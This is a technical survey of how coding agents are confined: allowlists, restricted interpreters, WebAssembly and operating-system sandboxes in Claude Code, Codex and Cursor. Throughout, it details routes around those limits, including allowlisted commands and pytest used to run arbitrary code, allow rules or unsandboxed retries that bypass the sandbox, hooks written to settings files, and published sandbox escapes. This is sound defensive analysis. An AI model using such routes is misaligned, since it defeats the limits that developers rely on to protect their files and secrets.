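Leaving a dangerous command off a denylist has no effect until the agent uses the command, and perhaps nobody notices even then. When a useful command is missing from an allowlist, the agent stops to ask or reports that it can't proceed, so the developer finds out quickly and can add it. An allowlist also excludes new software until somebody adds it.

The advantage of a list of permitted commands depends on the listed programs being as harmless as they look. Li tested 55 commands that used only ordinary inspection programs that a developer would readily allow. Each command used the program's own options to write a file or start another program. The eight checkers found the same start and end of every command as Bash did, but they still allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55. One agent had hand-written safeguards for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the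 commands.

An allow rule can also remove other protection. In Codex, a matching rule switched off the read-only sandbox in 39 of the 55 cases, although the sandbox on its own had prevented every lasting change to files. Li treats this as a defect, but OpenAI states in its documentation that an allow rule runs a command "outside the sandbox without prompting". A developer who adds a rule just to avoid the prompt could easily miss that the command will also run outside the sandbox.

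Entries that permit only some of a program's functions reduce the danger. The examples in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* allow one program only to view and list proposed code changes, and another only to read information from a computing cluster.

### Interpreters, build tools and test runners

Allowing a program that can run other programs may give an agent full access, even if the allowlist entry looks narrow. For example, a rule that allows `python *` lets the agent run any Python program it writes, including one that starts a shell, so the rest of the allowlist adds little protection.

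Anthropic reported that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created an allow rule for Bash commands. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command outright and another 43% had interpreter rules that were "essentially equivalent in practice". It isn't clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who had made a rule had given the agent full access, or only of those who had made a rule, which would mean that about half had.

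Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules that allow programs capable of running arbitrary code, so that commands can't skip the second model's review. It uses another, built-in list to identify these programs. Chen and Lin found that this list left out a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and they reported the omission to Anthropic.

It is easier to overlook the same problem with a test runner. Suppose that the developer with the failing test uses pytest, a common test runner for Python, and adds an allow rule for the exact command `pytest`, with no wildcard. The agent must also be able to edit the project's files, or it couldn't make a repair. It can then run any code it likes in two steps:

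1. It writes Python code in a test file or in the program under test.
2. It runs `pytest`, which loads the file and executes the code with all the developer's rights.

Together, the two permissions give the agent as much power as `python *`. A stricter pattern doesn't help, because the command text is already fixed and the part that varies is in a file. Stopping the agent from editing tests isn't enough either, because the tests run the program it is repairing. Build tools such as make, and package managers that run project scripts, have the same weakness because they take their instructions from files in the project.

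Li's replay of 48 recorded repair sessions shows how this limits even a careful checker. With pytest on its allowlist, the checker permitted 398 steps. In 44 of these, all test runs, a program had effects outside the intended limits. The sessions were ordinary repair work, so the effects weren't necessarily harmful, but the checker could not have prevented harmful ones.

### Fixed programs, fixed arguments, no shell

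An allowlist works well when the programs on it do a known job, each accepts only certain arguments, and the harness starts them without a shell. On Unix-like operating systems, the harness can do this by directly calling `execve`, a system call that starts a program with a given list of arguments. Characters such as semicolons and asterisks then lose the special meaning they have in Bash, so the harness can run the program with exactly the arguments it checked.

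Li built a gate called ShellPlan on this principle. It translates a limited subset of Bash into a plan, checks the plan, and executes it without passing any text to a shell. For each of about twenty programs, a specification lists the permitted options and, where necessary, gives the number of file names the program may receive. ShellPlan rejects any option that the specification doesn't mention, so an option left out by mistake is blocked rather than allowed. An earlier version without these specifications allowed 32 of the 55 commands that misused inspection programs.

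In its read-only setting, the finished version of Li's gate allowed none of 4,174 hostile test commands and sent 12 of 161 harmless read-only commands for review. These are strong results, but Li designed both the gate and the tests. Audits of two earlier versions found a total of 14 security faults, so such a gate is evidently hard to write correctly.

The gate can also block harmless work. Six leading models completed all 36 runs of standard development tasks with ShellPlan in place, but four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless runs, compared with 33 without it. The smaller models had more trouble finding an alternative after a refusal. In recorded sessions, ShellPlan allowed 75.2% of the read-only steps from one group of agents but none from another agent, because that agent began every command by changing folder, which ShellPlan doesn't support.

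A gate can also base its decision on the file that a command will affect. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes a gate that receives a structured action containing the operation, the files involved, and the identity of the program. The gate follows links to find each file's real location before deciding whether the agent may touch it. If the software that prepares these actions can't determine what a command will do, for instance because it contains a nested command, the gate doesn't approve it automatically. An agent can also submit a structured request directly, so there is no shell text to interpret.

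Jing ran 65 test payloads with and without the gate. 25 of them had effects outside the permitted area without the gate, and none did with it. The gate blocked no harmless payloads. The trial was small and used one author's cases. The gate also can't detect effects outside the file system or track how one statement affects the next.

### Lists for the failing test

For the failing test, a developer could reasonably start with these entries:

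| Action | List | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Show changed files | Allow, with fixed options | Git can start programs named in the project's own settings |
| Print or search source files | Allow | The same commands can print secrets.env |
| Run the tests | Allow only inside a sandbox | The tests can do whatever the sandbox permits |
| Install a library | Ask | The library's code may run during installation or testing |
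| Push code to a remote repository | Deny | Another form of the command may not match |

The first entry fits an allowlist well, particularly if the harness also checks the project's git settings, as ShellPlan does. The test command needs a sandbox because its text is the same whether or not the tests are harmless. Asking the developer to approve each run wouldn't help much, since the request would show only `pytest`.

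The developer should also add a rule that denies access to secrets.env. In Claude Code, such a rule covers the built-in file tools and the file commands that the harness recognises in Bash. It stops the agent from printing the file with one of those commands, which is probably the most common accident. But according to Anthropic's guide, the rule doesn't cover a search through the whole folder or a Python script that opens the file itself. The tests are Python scripts, so the developer still has to keep them from reading the real passwords, either with a sandbox rule for that file or by running them on a copy of the project with dummy passwords.

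## Smaller languages and restricted interpreters

A program can't open secrets.env if its interpreter has no functions for opening files. To build such an interpreter, programmers can either remove or guard the dangerous parts of a rich language such as Python, or write an interpreter that can't affect anything outside itself until the application around it supplies functions for doing so. The first approach has a long record of failure. The second has done much better, but it suits a narrower range of programs.

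### Removing the dangerous parts of Python

Python once came with a restricted mode. The Python documentation's *Restricted Execution* page describes a trusted program, the supervisor, that runs untrusted code in a "padded cell". The supervisor kept the usual function names but changed what the functions did. For example, it could replace `open` with a version that could read files from one folder but not write any. The rexec module provided the restricted functions, and the Bastion module limited access to objects. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used these modules to run small programs from web pages.

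Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3 because of "various known and not readily fixable security holes". In *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, Reifschneider warned PostgreSQL's developers that the database's built-in support for Python relied on rexec.

In 2010 a developer called Tav wrote a new Python sandbox and challenged Python's core developers to break it. The sandbox was soon broken. Victor Stinner, one of those developers, thought the idea was worth pursuing, added more protections and released the result as pysandbox. *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) describes the next three years. The first vulnerability turned up three months after the release, a second just after the fix, and others seven months later. In 2013 contestants in a security contest found two more in less than a day. One used a built-in function that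 had no obvious connection with files but could reveal their contents. Stinner took this as proof that blocking the functions that open files would never be enough.

The fixes also made pysandbox harder to use. Programs running in it could no longer delete an entry from a dictionary, Python's standard table of names and values. Stinner concluded that pysandbox was useless in practice for anything more complex than evaluating "1+(2*3)".

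In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Python's creator, van Rossum (2013), thanked Stinner for publishing a negative result. To a complaint that operating-system sandboxes aren't portable, he replied, "Honestly, I don't believe in portable security." Stinner's page for *pysandbox* now advises users to "run python in a sandbox, not the opposite".

### Why objects lead back to the runtime

Stinner had seen part of the problem a year earlier in *Add a frozendict builtin type* (2012), where he wrote that pysandbox was mostly a blacklist, so any omission would create a vulnerability. Denylists of shell commands have the same weakness, but the routes between objects that pysandbox had to block inside a running program are harder to list than commands.

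Python is a reflective language, meaning a running program can examine its own parts, such as the type of a value or the code that defined a function. Debuggers and test runners depend on this. It also means that the objects in a program's memory are linked to one another, and many of the links lead into the runtime, which is the interpreter and the libraries it has loaded. The runtime has to open files itself, for instance to load a library, so the function that opens files stays in memory even after a sandbox has hidden its name from the untrusted program.

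Let $S$ be the objects that the untrusted program starts with, and let $D$ be the objects that give access to files, the network or other programs. Let $\text{Reach}(S)$ be everything the program can get to from $S$ by following links, any number of them in a row. The sandbox holds only if

$$\text{Reach}(S) \cap D = \emptyset$$

Hiding a name removes an object from $S$, but the object remains in $\text{Reach}(S)$ if any other route leads to it. The sandbox's developer has to find and cut every route, because an attacker needs only one. In pysandbox, a bug anywhere in Python's core could open such a route. Stinner counted more than 126,000 lines of C code in just two directories of Python 3.4's source.

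### Java's Security Manager

Java's designers added permission checks to the objects in $D$ instead of removing the routes to them. Java's library code called a component named the Security Manager to check permissions before opening a file or a network connection. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, describes its history. The Security Manager dates from Java 1.0, when web browsers downloaded small programs called applets and ran them on the user's machine. Java had only eight core packages then, so adding the checks was feasible. The libraries grew quickly, and in Java 1.2 the designers changed the rules so that all code was untrusted by default and needed a specific permission for each resource.

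Under these rules, the Security Manager checked all the running code that had led to a request. If an untrusted plug-in asked a trusted library to read a file, the request failed unless both had permission. This stopped the plug-in from using the library's permissions, but it could also block harmless requests. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of a program that asks for the local time. Java has to read its time-zone file to answer, so if the program has no permission to read files, the time library must explicitly assert its own. More than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their privileges in this way. Java's developers had to review every change to these methods.

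The Security Manager was also hard for application developers to use. A developer who only wanted to stop an application from reading files outside one folder had to work out and grant every other permission the application needed, because there was no rule for allowing everything except reading other files. Mullan and Buckley report that few applications enabled the Security Manager, and that most of those granted all permissions to their own code.

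OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal in Java 17 and permanently disabled it in Java 24, mainly because it was little used and took a lot of work to maintain. Java's history is therefore weaker evidence than Python's that such a design can't be made secure, but it suggests that few developers are willing to use one.

Foojay's *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security* objects that without the Security Manager, library code runs with all the permissions of its Java process. This is true, and the containers and operating-system controls that Mullan and Buckley recommend instead don't fully solve the problem. They restrict the whole process, so they can't easily give one library fewer rights than the application that uses it.

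### Starting from nothing

When Stinner gave up on pysandbox, D'Aprano (2013) asked in *The pysandbox project is broken* whether it would be productive to write an independent version of Python designed for sandboxing from the start. Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is roughly that, a small interpreter for a subset of Python, intended for unreviewed programs written by a language model.

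Pydantic's *Monty* page gives an example in which a model works out how long a bar of chocolate could power a 10-watt light bulb. The model may call one tool, `nutrition`, which looks up a food. It writes a three-line program that calls the tool, does the arithmetic and prints the answer. The program then runs as follows:

1. A parser turns the program's text into a syntax tree, which records how its statements and expressions fit together.
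2. Monty rejects the program if the tree contains a construct that it doesn't support.
3. It translates the tree into its own instructions and executes them with its own versions of numbers, text and lists. The standard Python interpreter plays no part.
4. When execution reaches `nutrition`, a name that Monty doesn't define, it pauses and passes the name and the argument "chocolate bar" to the host, which is the application that started it.
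5. If the host has supplied a function with that name, it runs the function and returns the result, 230 kilocalories. Otherwise the program gets an error.
6. The program resumes and calculates $230 \times 4184 / (10 \times 3600) \approx 26.7$ hours.

The check in step 2 looks only at the program's structure, as a text filter does, but it doesn't have to predict what the program will do, because no program in the language can open a file unless the host provides a way to do it. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this guarantee, since it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. In terms of the condition above, $D$ is empty until the host adds something to it.

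The remaining risk comes from what the host adds, because a host function runs with all the application's rights. Pydantic's *Security Model* notes that a function that reads any path it receives gives the program unrestricted access to files. `nutrition` is safer because it takes only the name of a food. The host can also let a program use a single folder. Monty opens that folder once and carries out every file operation relative to it, so a path that leads outside it fails.

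Starlark follows the same design for a different reason. It is the configuration language of Bazel, a tool that builds large programs from their source code. Bazel's *Design of Skylark* (2017), which uses the language's earlier name, explains that evaluating a build file always had to give the same result, and that Bazel had to evaluate many files in parallel. Starlark has Python's syntax, but to meet these requirements it has no access to files or the date and time, and it always goes through a dictionary in the same order. According to Bazel's *Starlark Language*, it leaves out most of Python's features. An application that embeds Starlark can add its own functions and data types. Much of the security is a by-product of these restrictions, since a program can't leak files it can't read. Monty is less strict about repeatable results and lets programs read the clock and use random numbers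 unless the host turns this off.

### Allowlists on top of ordinary Python

Other systems accept only listed constructs and functions but still depend on the standard Python interpreter. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, built at the bank Capital One. STELP parses a program and checks its syntax tree against a configuration that lists what is allowed. It then goes through the tree statement by statement, producing and running a version of the program with added controls, such as time limits. In the main experiment, the configuration allowed 25 built-in functions and eight standard modules, and limited each program's running time to 200 milliseconds.

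To test STELP, Shinde and colleagues started with the 164 short programs in HumanEval, a widely used set of Python exercises. They had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, insert flaws of twelve kinds, including infinite loops and access to files outside the program's business. Human annotators removed the faulty samples, which left 470 unsafe programs and a total of 634. They ran the same programs through CodeShield, a tool from Meta that looks for known insecure patterns:

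| System | Unsafe programs blocked | Safe programs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| STELP | 100% | 98.1% |
| CodeShield | 68% | 93% |

STELP's perfect score shows little about how it would do on new programs. Shinde and colleagues wrote the configuration by hand, giving it the minimum permissions that the safe programs needed, then tuned it slightly and tested it on those same programs. STELP stopped 311 of the 470 unsafe programs because they called a function that the configuration didn't allow. A configuration that allows so few functions would probably also block a lot of useful code outside simple exercises. About 30 of the other blocks look like ordinary program errors, such as division by zero. Nobody designed the unsafe programs to get past STELP.

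The results on repair may matter more for agents. When STELP blocked a program, a second model explained why in plain language, and the first model rewrote the code. Shinde and colleagues report that this fixed 90.2% of the samples in fewer than two retries. With the checks, the median program took 0.19 milliseconds longer than in ordinary Python, and the slowest took 520 milliseconds longer.

A program that passes STELP's checks still shares memory with the objects that pysandbox tried to hide. The allowlist leaves far fewer ways to reach them, but any entry on it could provide one.

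This has happened to smolagents, Hugging Face's software library for agents that act by writing Python. Its local executor also walks through the syntax tree one operation at a time and accepts imports only from a list of authorised modules. *CVE-2025-5120 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records an escape from version 1.14.0 that exploited modules and functions on the permitted list. GitLab's security advisory database lists the flaw as fixed in version 1.17.0. Hugging Face describes the executor as only a first layer of security. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, advises developers not to add to the list of authorised imports. It recommends limiting such programs to tasks such as tool calls, logic and maths, and writing a specific, constrained tool for anything that needs a database or the internet.

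### When the interpreter has a bug

Monty's design leaves no route from its objects to the standard Python runtime, but this assumes that Monty works as designed. In spring 2026, Pydantic offered $5,000 to the first person to read a secret that Monty was supposed to protect, and someone obtained it in less than 48 hours. Hewitt (2026) reports in *Hack Monty* that the company received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses.

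Monty is written in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A few passages in Monty's source turn off some of the compiler's checks, and they were safe only if the component that frees unused memory never freed an object still in use. It sometimes did, and an attacker could exploit the resulting error to run code with the full rights of the process.

Pydantic fixed the fault. Unlike the repairs to pysandbox, the fix didn't take features away from programmers, because the fault was in how Monty managed memory, not in what the language allowed. Monty also has much less code that needs the closest review. Hewitt describes a fresh audit of the few passages that switch off the compiler's checks, whereas Stinner would have had to audit the whole Python core.

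A second contest began at the end of May 2026, and according to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped. This is encouraging, but one contest can't show that no faults remain, and Pydantic expects minor bugs to keep turning up. The company has since moved Monty out of the host application into a separate process that starts without environment variables, so an attacker who broke out would no longer find passwords there. But by default the process doesn't run in a container or any other operating-system sandbox, so on a developer's own machine the attacker could still open secrets.env. By November 2026, Pydantic (2026) had labelled Monty stable enough for production use.

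### WebAssembly

WebAssembly can confine a program without restricting the language it is written in. It is a compact instruction format that web browsers and other hosts can run. Developers can compile programs written in C, Rust and other languages into WebAssembly modules.

A module works in its own linear memory, a row of bytes numbered from zero and separate from the host's memory. If the linear memory has $m$ bytes, the module can read or write $w$ bytes at address $a$ only if

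$$a + w \le m$$

A module with 65,536 bytes of memory, for example, can read four bytes at address 65,532, but trying to read four bytes at 65,533 stops it. No address refers to the host's memory, so the module cannot access it. The module's instructions let it calculate, use its own memory and call functions. To open a file or read the clock, it must import a function from the host, which controls which functions are available, as it does with `nutrition`.

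Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter, which is written in C, compiled to WebAssembly. A program running in Pyodide can use reflection to reach any part of the Python runtime. But the whole runtime is inside the WebAssembly module, so the program can affect things outside the module only through the functions the module imports. This is close to what Stinner recommended when he gave up on pysandbox.

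NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* applies the idea to an agent that draws charts. The agent's server sends the Python code written by the model to the user's browser, where Pyodide runs it. Because the code doesn't run on the server, malicious code can't damage the server or reach other users through it. The browser also limits the harm it can do to the user's machine.

WebAssembly can also limit the damage from bugs in a small interpreter. Willison's *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* describes compiling Monty into a WebAssembly module. A memory error in Monty would then affect only the module's memory, unless the software that runs the module also had a bug. WebAssembly gives less protection against crashes. Pydantic notes that if the browser's JavaScript engine fails or runs out of memory, the host can still crash too.

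Starting a full Python interpreter for every short calculation can be slow. By Pydantic's own measurements, a new Monty sandbox is ready in 0.8 milliseconds, one that uses WebAssembly outside a browser takes 16, and Pyodide takes 2,700. The comparison favours Monty because its figure is for a process that was already running, while the others started from scratch. Even so, Pyodide's delay of nearly three seconds is noticeable when an agent needs a new sandbox for each calculation.

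### What programs lose

Pydantic's *Limitations* lists about thirty standard modules that Monty provides, most of them only in part. Monty can't load third-party packages from PyPI. It leaves out network sockets, threads and the ability to start other programs because they would breach the sandbox. Other features are missing because nobody has added them yet. Like pysandbox, Monty doesn't let code delete dictionary entries.

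After a clear error like that, the agent usually needs one more turn to rewrite the program. Silent differences are more dangerous. In ordinary Python, a class can define when its objects count as true or false, so an empty shopping basket, for example, can count as false. Monty ignores one standard way of defining this and treats every such object as true. A program that relied on that definition could take the wrong branch and report a wrong answer without any error.

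Python compiled to WebAssembly keeps much more of the language. NVIDIA says that Pyodide can install many packages that include native extensions, which are parts written in a language such as C and compiled to machine instructions. But an extension compiled for the developer's processor won't run in WebAssembly, so someone has to build a separate version. The interpreter also has limits. PyMode, a project that runs Python this way on a web-hosting service, has no ordinary sockets, no threads and no way to start another program, according to its *Limitations*.

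None of this matters much for a calculation or a series of tool calls. The model writes the program from scratch, so it can keep to the features the interpreter has, and it can try again if it makes a mistake. A program that adds up a hundred thousand numbers needs only the numbers and a loop. One that looks up three customers and compares their orders also needs a function for each lookup, and the host can check the arguments on every call. Running such programs in a small interpreter gives the agent most of the benefit of code without granting the code the user's permissions.

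The failing test is different because it belongs to an existing project written for ordinary Python. Monty can't load pytest, which is a third-party package. The model could rewrite the project to fit a smaller language, but passing the tests then wouldn't show that the original works. Pyodide might be able to run the tests of a simple project written entirely in Python. If the tests start a server, use several threads or load a native extension that nobody has built for WebAssembly, they will fail there for reasons unrelated to the bug. Build tools such as make are an even worse fit because they mainly start other programs.

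A developer could try to get around this by giving Monty a host function called `run_tests`. The interpreter would control the short script that calls the function, but the tests would run outside it with all the developer's rights, as they do when `pytest` is on an allowlist. The developer could still use Monty for part of the job, such as sorting through thousands of lines of test output. But the tests need ordinary Python, so any boundary has to go around the whole Python process and every program it starts.

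## Operating-system sandboxes on the user's machine

The kernel can draw that boundary, because the tests already have to ask it for every file and network connection. Normally it checks only whether the developer's account has permission, but with a sandbox it also checks where the request leads. Let $W$ be the files in the folders that the sandbox makes writable, and $P$ the protected files among them. A process can write to a file $f$ only if

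$$\text{the user may write } f \;\wedge\; f \in W \;\wedge\; f \notin P$$

The sandbox can only take rights away, and nothing in this condition depends on the text of the command.

### Why the spelling no longer matters

No matter how a program spells or computes the name notes.txt, it makes the same kind of request to the kernel to open the file. Linux has only a handful of system calls that open a file by name, and installing new software doesn't add more. They all run the same kernel code, which follows the name through folders and links until it reaches a particular file.

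NVIDIA concludes that operating-system limits should make lists of forbidden commands redundant, though a list may still help if the sandbox is misconfigured.

Path names can still cause trouble while a harness is setting up the sandbox. Zed's *Sandboxing*, the documentation of a code editor with its own agent, explains that a path can later lead to a different file. If the user approves access to one folder and a link then redirects the path, the sandbox could give access to the wrong folder. On Linux, Zed avoids this by opening the approved folder and keeping it open, so the permission stays with that folder even if the path changes. Plaskett lists six past sandbox escapes in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, two of which involved links.

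### One test run inside a sandbox

Suppose the developer works on Linux, has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, and has added a rule that denies reading secrets.env. The agent asks to run `pytest`. Going by Anthropic's documentation, the run looks roughly like this:

1. The harness turns its settings into a list of limits. The project and a temporary folder are writable, most of the disk is readable, and secrets.env is off limits. The harness then starts a helper program, bubblewrap, and gives it the limits and the command.
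2. Bubblewrap has the kernel set up a private view of the machine. In this view, the disk is read-only outside the writable folders. The only way to the network is through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks destinations.
3. Bubblewrap starts Bash inside this view, Bash starts Python, and Python loads the tests. Each process inherits the limits of the one that started it.
4. The tests read the source code and save their results in the project folder. The kernel allows both.
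5. One test tries to delete a photograph in the developer's home folder, and the kernel returns the error "Read-only file system". Another tries to connect directly to a remote database and gets "Network is unreachable". A test that tries to read secrets.env doesn't get the passwords.
6. The test runner prints these errors with its other results, and the harness adds the output to the prompt. If the proxy refused a connection, the harness also names the host. The agent can then try something else or ask to run the command without the sandbox.

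Errors caused by the sandbox can mislead the agent. If a test fails only because the sandbox blocks access to its database, the agent may try to fix code that already works.

### Namespaces, Landlock, seccomp and Seatbelt

On Linux, the private view comes from namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes their own version of something the whole machine normally shares. A mount namespace gives them their own folder tree, in which a folder can be read-only or missing. A network namespace gives them their own network connections, or none at all. Bubblewrap creates the namespaces, attaches the real folders to the new tree, and starts the command there.

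A user namespace lets ordinary users do this without administrator rights. Inside it, a process counts as an administrator but gains no administrator rights over the real machine. Cursor's *Run Modes* warns that scripts in its Linux sandbox see the administrator's user ID, 0, instead of the developer's.

Attackers have exploited user namespaces, so Ubuntu has restricted them since version 23.10. On some versions, bubblewrap can't start until the user installs an extra profile. Without bubblewrap, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox, even when the developer has turned the sandbox on. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code refuse to start instead.

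Landlock, another Linux feature, restricts a process without building a new folder tree. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the kinds of access to keep in each, and loses those kinds of access everywhere else. It can tighten these limits later but never loosen them, and every process it starts inherits them. Cursor uses Landlock where it can and bubblewrap otherwise.

A seccomp filter restricts which system calls a process can make. The kernel runs the filter at every call and gives it the call's number and raw arguments. When a process opens a file, one of those arguments is the memory address of the file's name. The filter can't read the memory at that address, so it can block a whole class of calls but can't tell notes.txt from secrets.env.

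Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. Without the filter, a sandboxed program could use these sockets to trigger actions by a program outside the sandbox. Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp together by default.

On macOS, all three products use Seatbelt, which is built into the system. The harness writes a profile, and a program called `sandbox-exec` starts the command under it. Plaskett prints a profile from Claude Code that forbids everything its rules don't allow. In simplified form, four of the rules are:

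```
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/project"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/project/.claude/settings.json"))
```

The second rule lets the command read any file that the developer can read. The full profile allows writing in twelve places, including the project, and then protects settings files one by one.

All these mechanisms depend on the kernel, so a kernel flaw could defeat them. This is the main reason to consider a virtual machine.

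### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

The three products set similar boundaries but differ in when they apply them. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and Cursor's page on run modes and *sandbox.json reference*.

| | Claude Code | Codex (May 2026) | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes | Yes, for shell commands that can run in it and aren't on the allowlist |
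| Commands can read | Most of the disk | Most of the disk | Most of the disk |
| Commands can write | Project and a temporary folder | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Read-only inside the project | Harness and editor settings, shell startup files, git's hooks and configuration | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Most harness and editor settings, git's hooks and configuration |
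| Network | New hosts need approval | Off | Open to a built-in list of common development sites |
| Who approves a run without the sandbox | The user, a classifier or an existing allow rule, depending on settings | The user, or a reviewing model if the user chooses | A classifier, in the recommended mode |

Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default, as it was when Plaskett compared the products in May 2026. At the end of that month, Cursor introduced a new recommended mode in which a second model reviews commands that need to run outside the sandbox. In October it added a setting that limits read access to the project and the system files that common tools need.

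Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so the agent can't commit its work from inside the sandbox. Claude Code mainly protects the parts of that folder that can make git start other programs, so commits still work. Codex's rule is simpler and probably safer, but it means routine commits have to run outside the sandbox.

Developers may accept these limits because they also reduce interruptions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Anthropic says the reduction was safe, but it doesn't describe the tasks or compare the number of harmful actions before and after, so the figure measures only convenience. A large cut is plausible for jobs like the failing test, where most steps stay inside the project. It also depends on using the mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking, because Claude Code's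 other sandbox mode keeps the usual prompts.

### Broad read access

Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains that Codex by default lets commands read files almost anywhere. This is convenient because Python, its libraries and other development tools are scattered across the disk, and hiding the wrong folder can break them. But the developer's login keys are on the same disk. Anthropic warns that Claude Code also leaves credential files readable by default and has no built-in list to protect them.

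Broad read access is tolerable only if the network limits hold. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send the keys to a stranger, and without file limits, it could change the system to gain network access. Even with both, anything the tests print goes to the company that runs the model.

The developer can protect secrets.env in all three products, though the details differ:

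- In Claude Code, once the sandbox is on, the harness adds the permission rule against reading the file to the sandbox's limits, so the rule covers the tests too. A rule written only in the sandbox settings is weaker, because the agent's built-in file-reading tool ignores it.
- In Cursor, the developer can list the file in `.cursorignore`, which hides files from the agent. Sandboxed commands can't edit that list.
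- In Codex, a beta feature called permission profiles can deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex normally ignores these profiles if any loaded settings file or command-line option selects one of the older sandbox modes. A developer could easily write the rule and not notice that it has no effect.

### Hooks and tool servers

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Its built-in tools for reading and editing files follow permission rules instead. Hooks, which are commands the harness runs at set points in a session, have the developer's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, such as database queries. If a prompt injection makes the agent misuse a database tool, the sandbox won't limit the damage. Cursor also sandboxes only shell commands, and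 in its recommended mode it relies on an allowlist and a classifier for calls to MCP servers.

According to Anthropic's guide to isolation, the Bash sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs, like the developer's run on the failing test. Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's sandbox runtime, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to any program. NVIDIA likewise recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts.

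Because Claude Code has to write to its own settings folder, a sandbox around the whole process must allow those writes. A hijacked session could then add a hook there, which would run without a sandbox the next time the developer started Claude Code normally. The runtime blocks some of these writes itself, but the developer has to deny the rest.

### When work fails inside the sandbox

Some ordinary development tools don't work in these sandboxes. Anthropic names Docker, most database drivers, and a file-watching program used by a popular test runner. For example, the failing test might need a database that the developer has started on the same machine. On Linux, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can't reach that database directly, because the command has its own private network.

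Anthropic's documentation suggests running such a command outside the sandbox by adding it to a list of excluded commands. But excluding `pytest` would let the agent run any code, just as it could when `pytest` was on an allowlist. Anthropic warns that excluding any script the agent can change carries the same risk.

In Claude Code, an existing rule that allows `pytest` also approves a retry without the sandbox. If the first run fails because of the sandbox, the agent can repeat it with full access without prompting the developer. Developers can turn off such retries with a setting that Anthropic calls strict sandbox mode.

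Users can be tempted to loosen a sandbox's rules when it interferes with their work. In the forum thread *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox*, a Cursor user asks to bypass the sandbox "because so many things fail there which wastes time". One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but users will probably soon turn off a sandbox that often breaks ordinary work.

Granting a command a narrow exception is safer than excluding it from the sandbox. A tool that fails because it needs one more folder or website can be given access to just that and stay in the sandbox. OpenAI forbids its own staff to run Codex without a sandbox, and its sample settings make a general development folder writable in advance. That should prevent many failures, but it also lets an agent working on one project change other projects in that folder.

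### Weaker support on Windows

Claude Code has no sandbox for programs that run directly on Windows. Developers who want one have to run Claude Code inside WSL2, which runs Linux within Windows, or use a container or virtual machine. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

Wiesen explains why Windows' built-in tools didn't suit a coding agent. AppContainer is for applications whose needs are known in advance, while an agent may run almost any program. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, is separate from the developer's real project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Windows can also label programs as less trusted, but using this label to give Codex access to the project would have given every other program with that label access too.

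OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. The prototype gave Codex's commands a set of extra identities, $I$, and Windows allowed a write to a file $f$ only if

$$\text{the user may write } f \;\wedge\; \exists\, i \in I:\ i \text{ may write } f$$

The setup program created an identity for the sandbox and gave that identity write access to the project, except for folders such as `.git`. The set $I$ also includes "Everyone", so the sandbox can still write to any file that Windows lets every user change.

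The prototype's network limits were much weaker. The prototype set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore those variables. The current version runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks one of those accounts from the network. Setting this up requires administrator rights, so OpenAI still offers the older design as a weaker fallback for computers where company policy prevents the setup.

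Zed warns that even when the agent runs in WSL, a command might be able to write outside the permitted folders if the project is on the Windows drive, because Linux can't reliably keep track of a particular file there. Zed's developers couldn't exploit this in testing, but they don't guarantee that nobody else can.

### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

The sandbox limits a process while it runs, but files the process wrote stay on the disk afterwards. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports seven weaknesses in Cursor, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In four of them, the agent wrote a file inside the project, as the sandbox allowed. A program outside the sandbox, such as part of the code editor, later ran the file or followed settings in it with the developer's full rights.

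The other three had different causes. One sandbox profile allowed everything that it didn't specifically forbid, one permitted command could do more than its name suggested, and one background service outside the sandbox accepted requests from the agent.

The products' makers have fixed five of the seven. Google lowered the severity of the two in Antigravity, saying they are hard to exploit and require, for example, the developer to trust a malicious project. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports the researchers' reply that developers face this risk every day. The reply is persuasive for anyone who regularly opens strangers' code.

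The condition for avoiding this kind of escape resembles the one for Python objects. Let $X$ be the files that programs outside the sandbox will run or take instructions from. The boundary holds only if

$$(W \setminus P) \cap X = \emptyset$$

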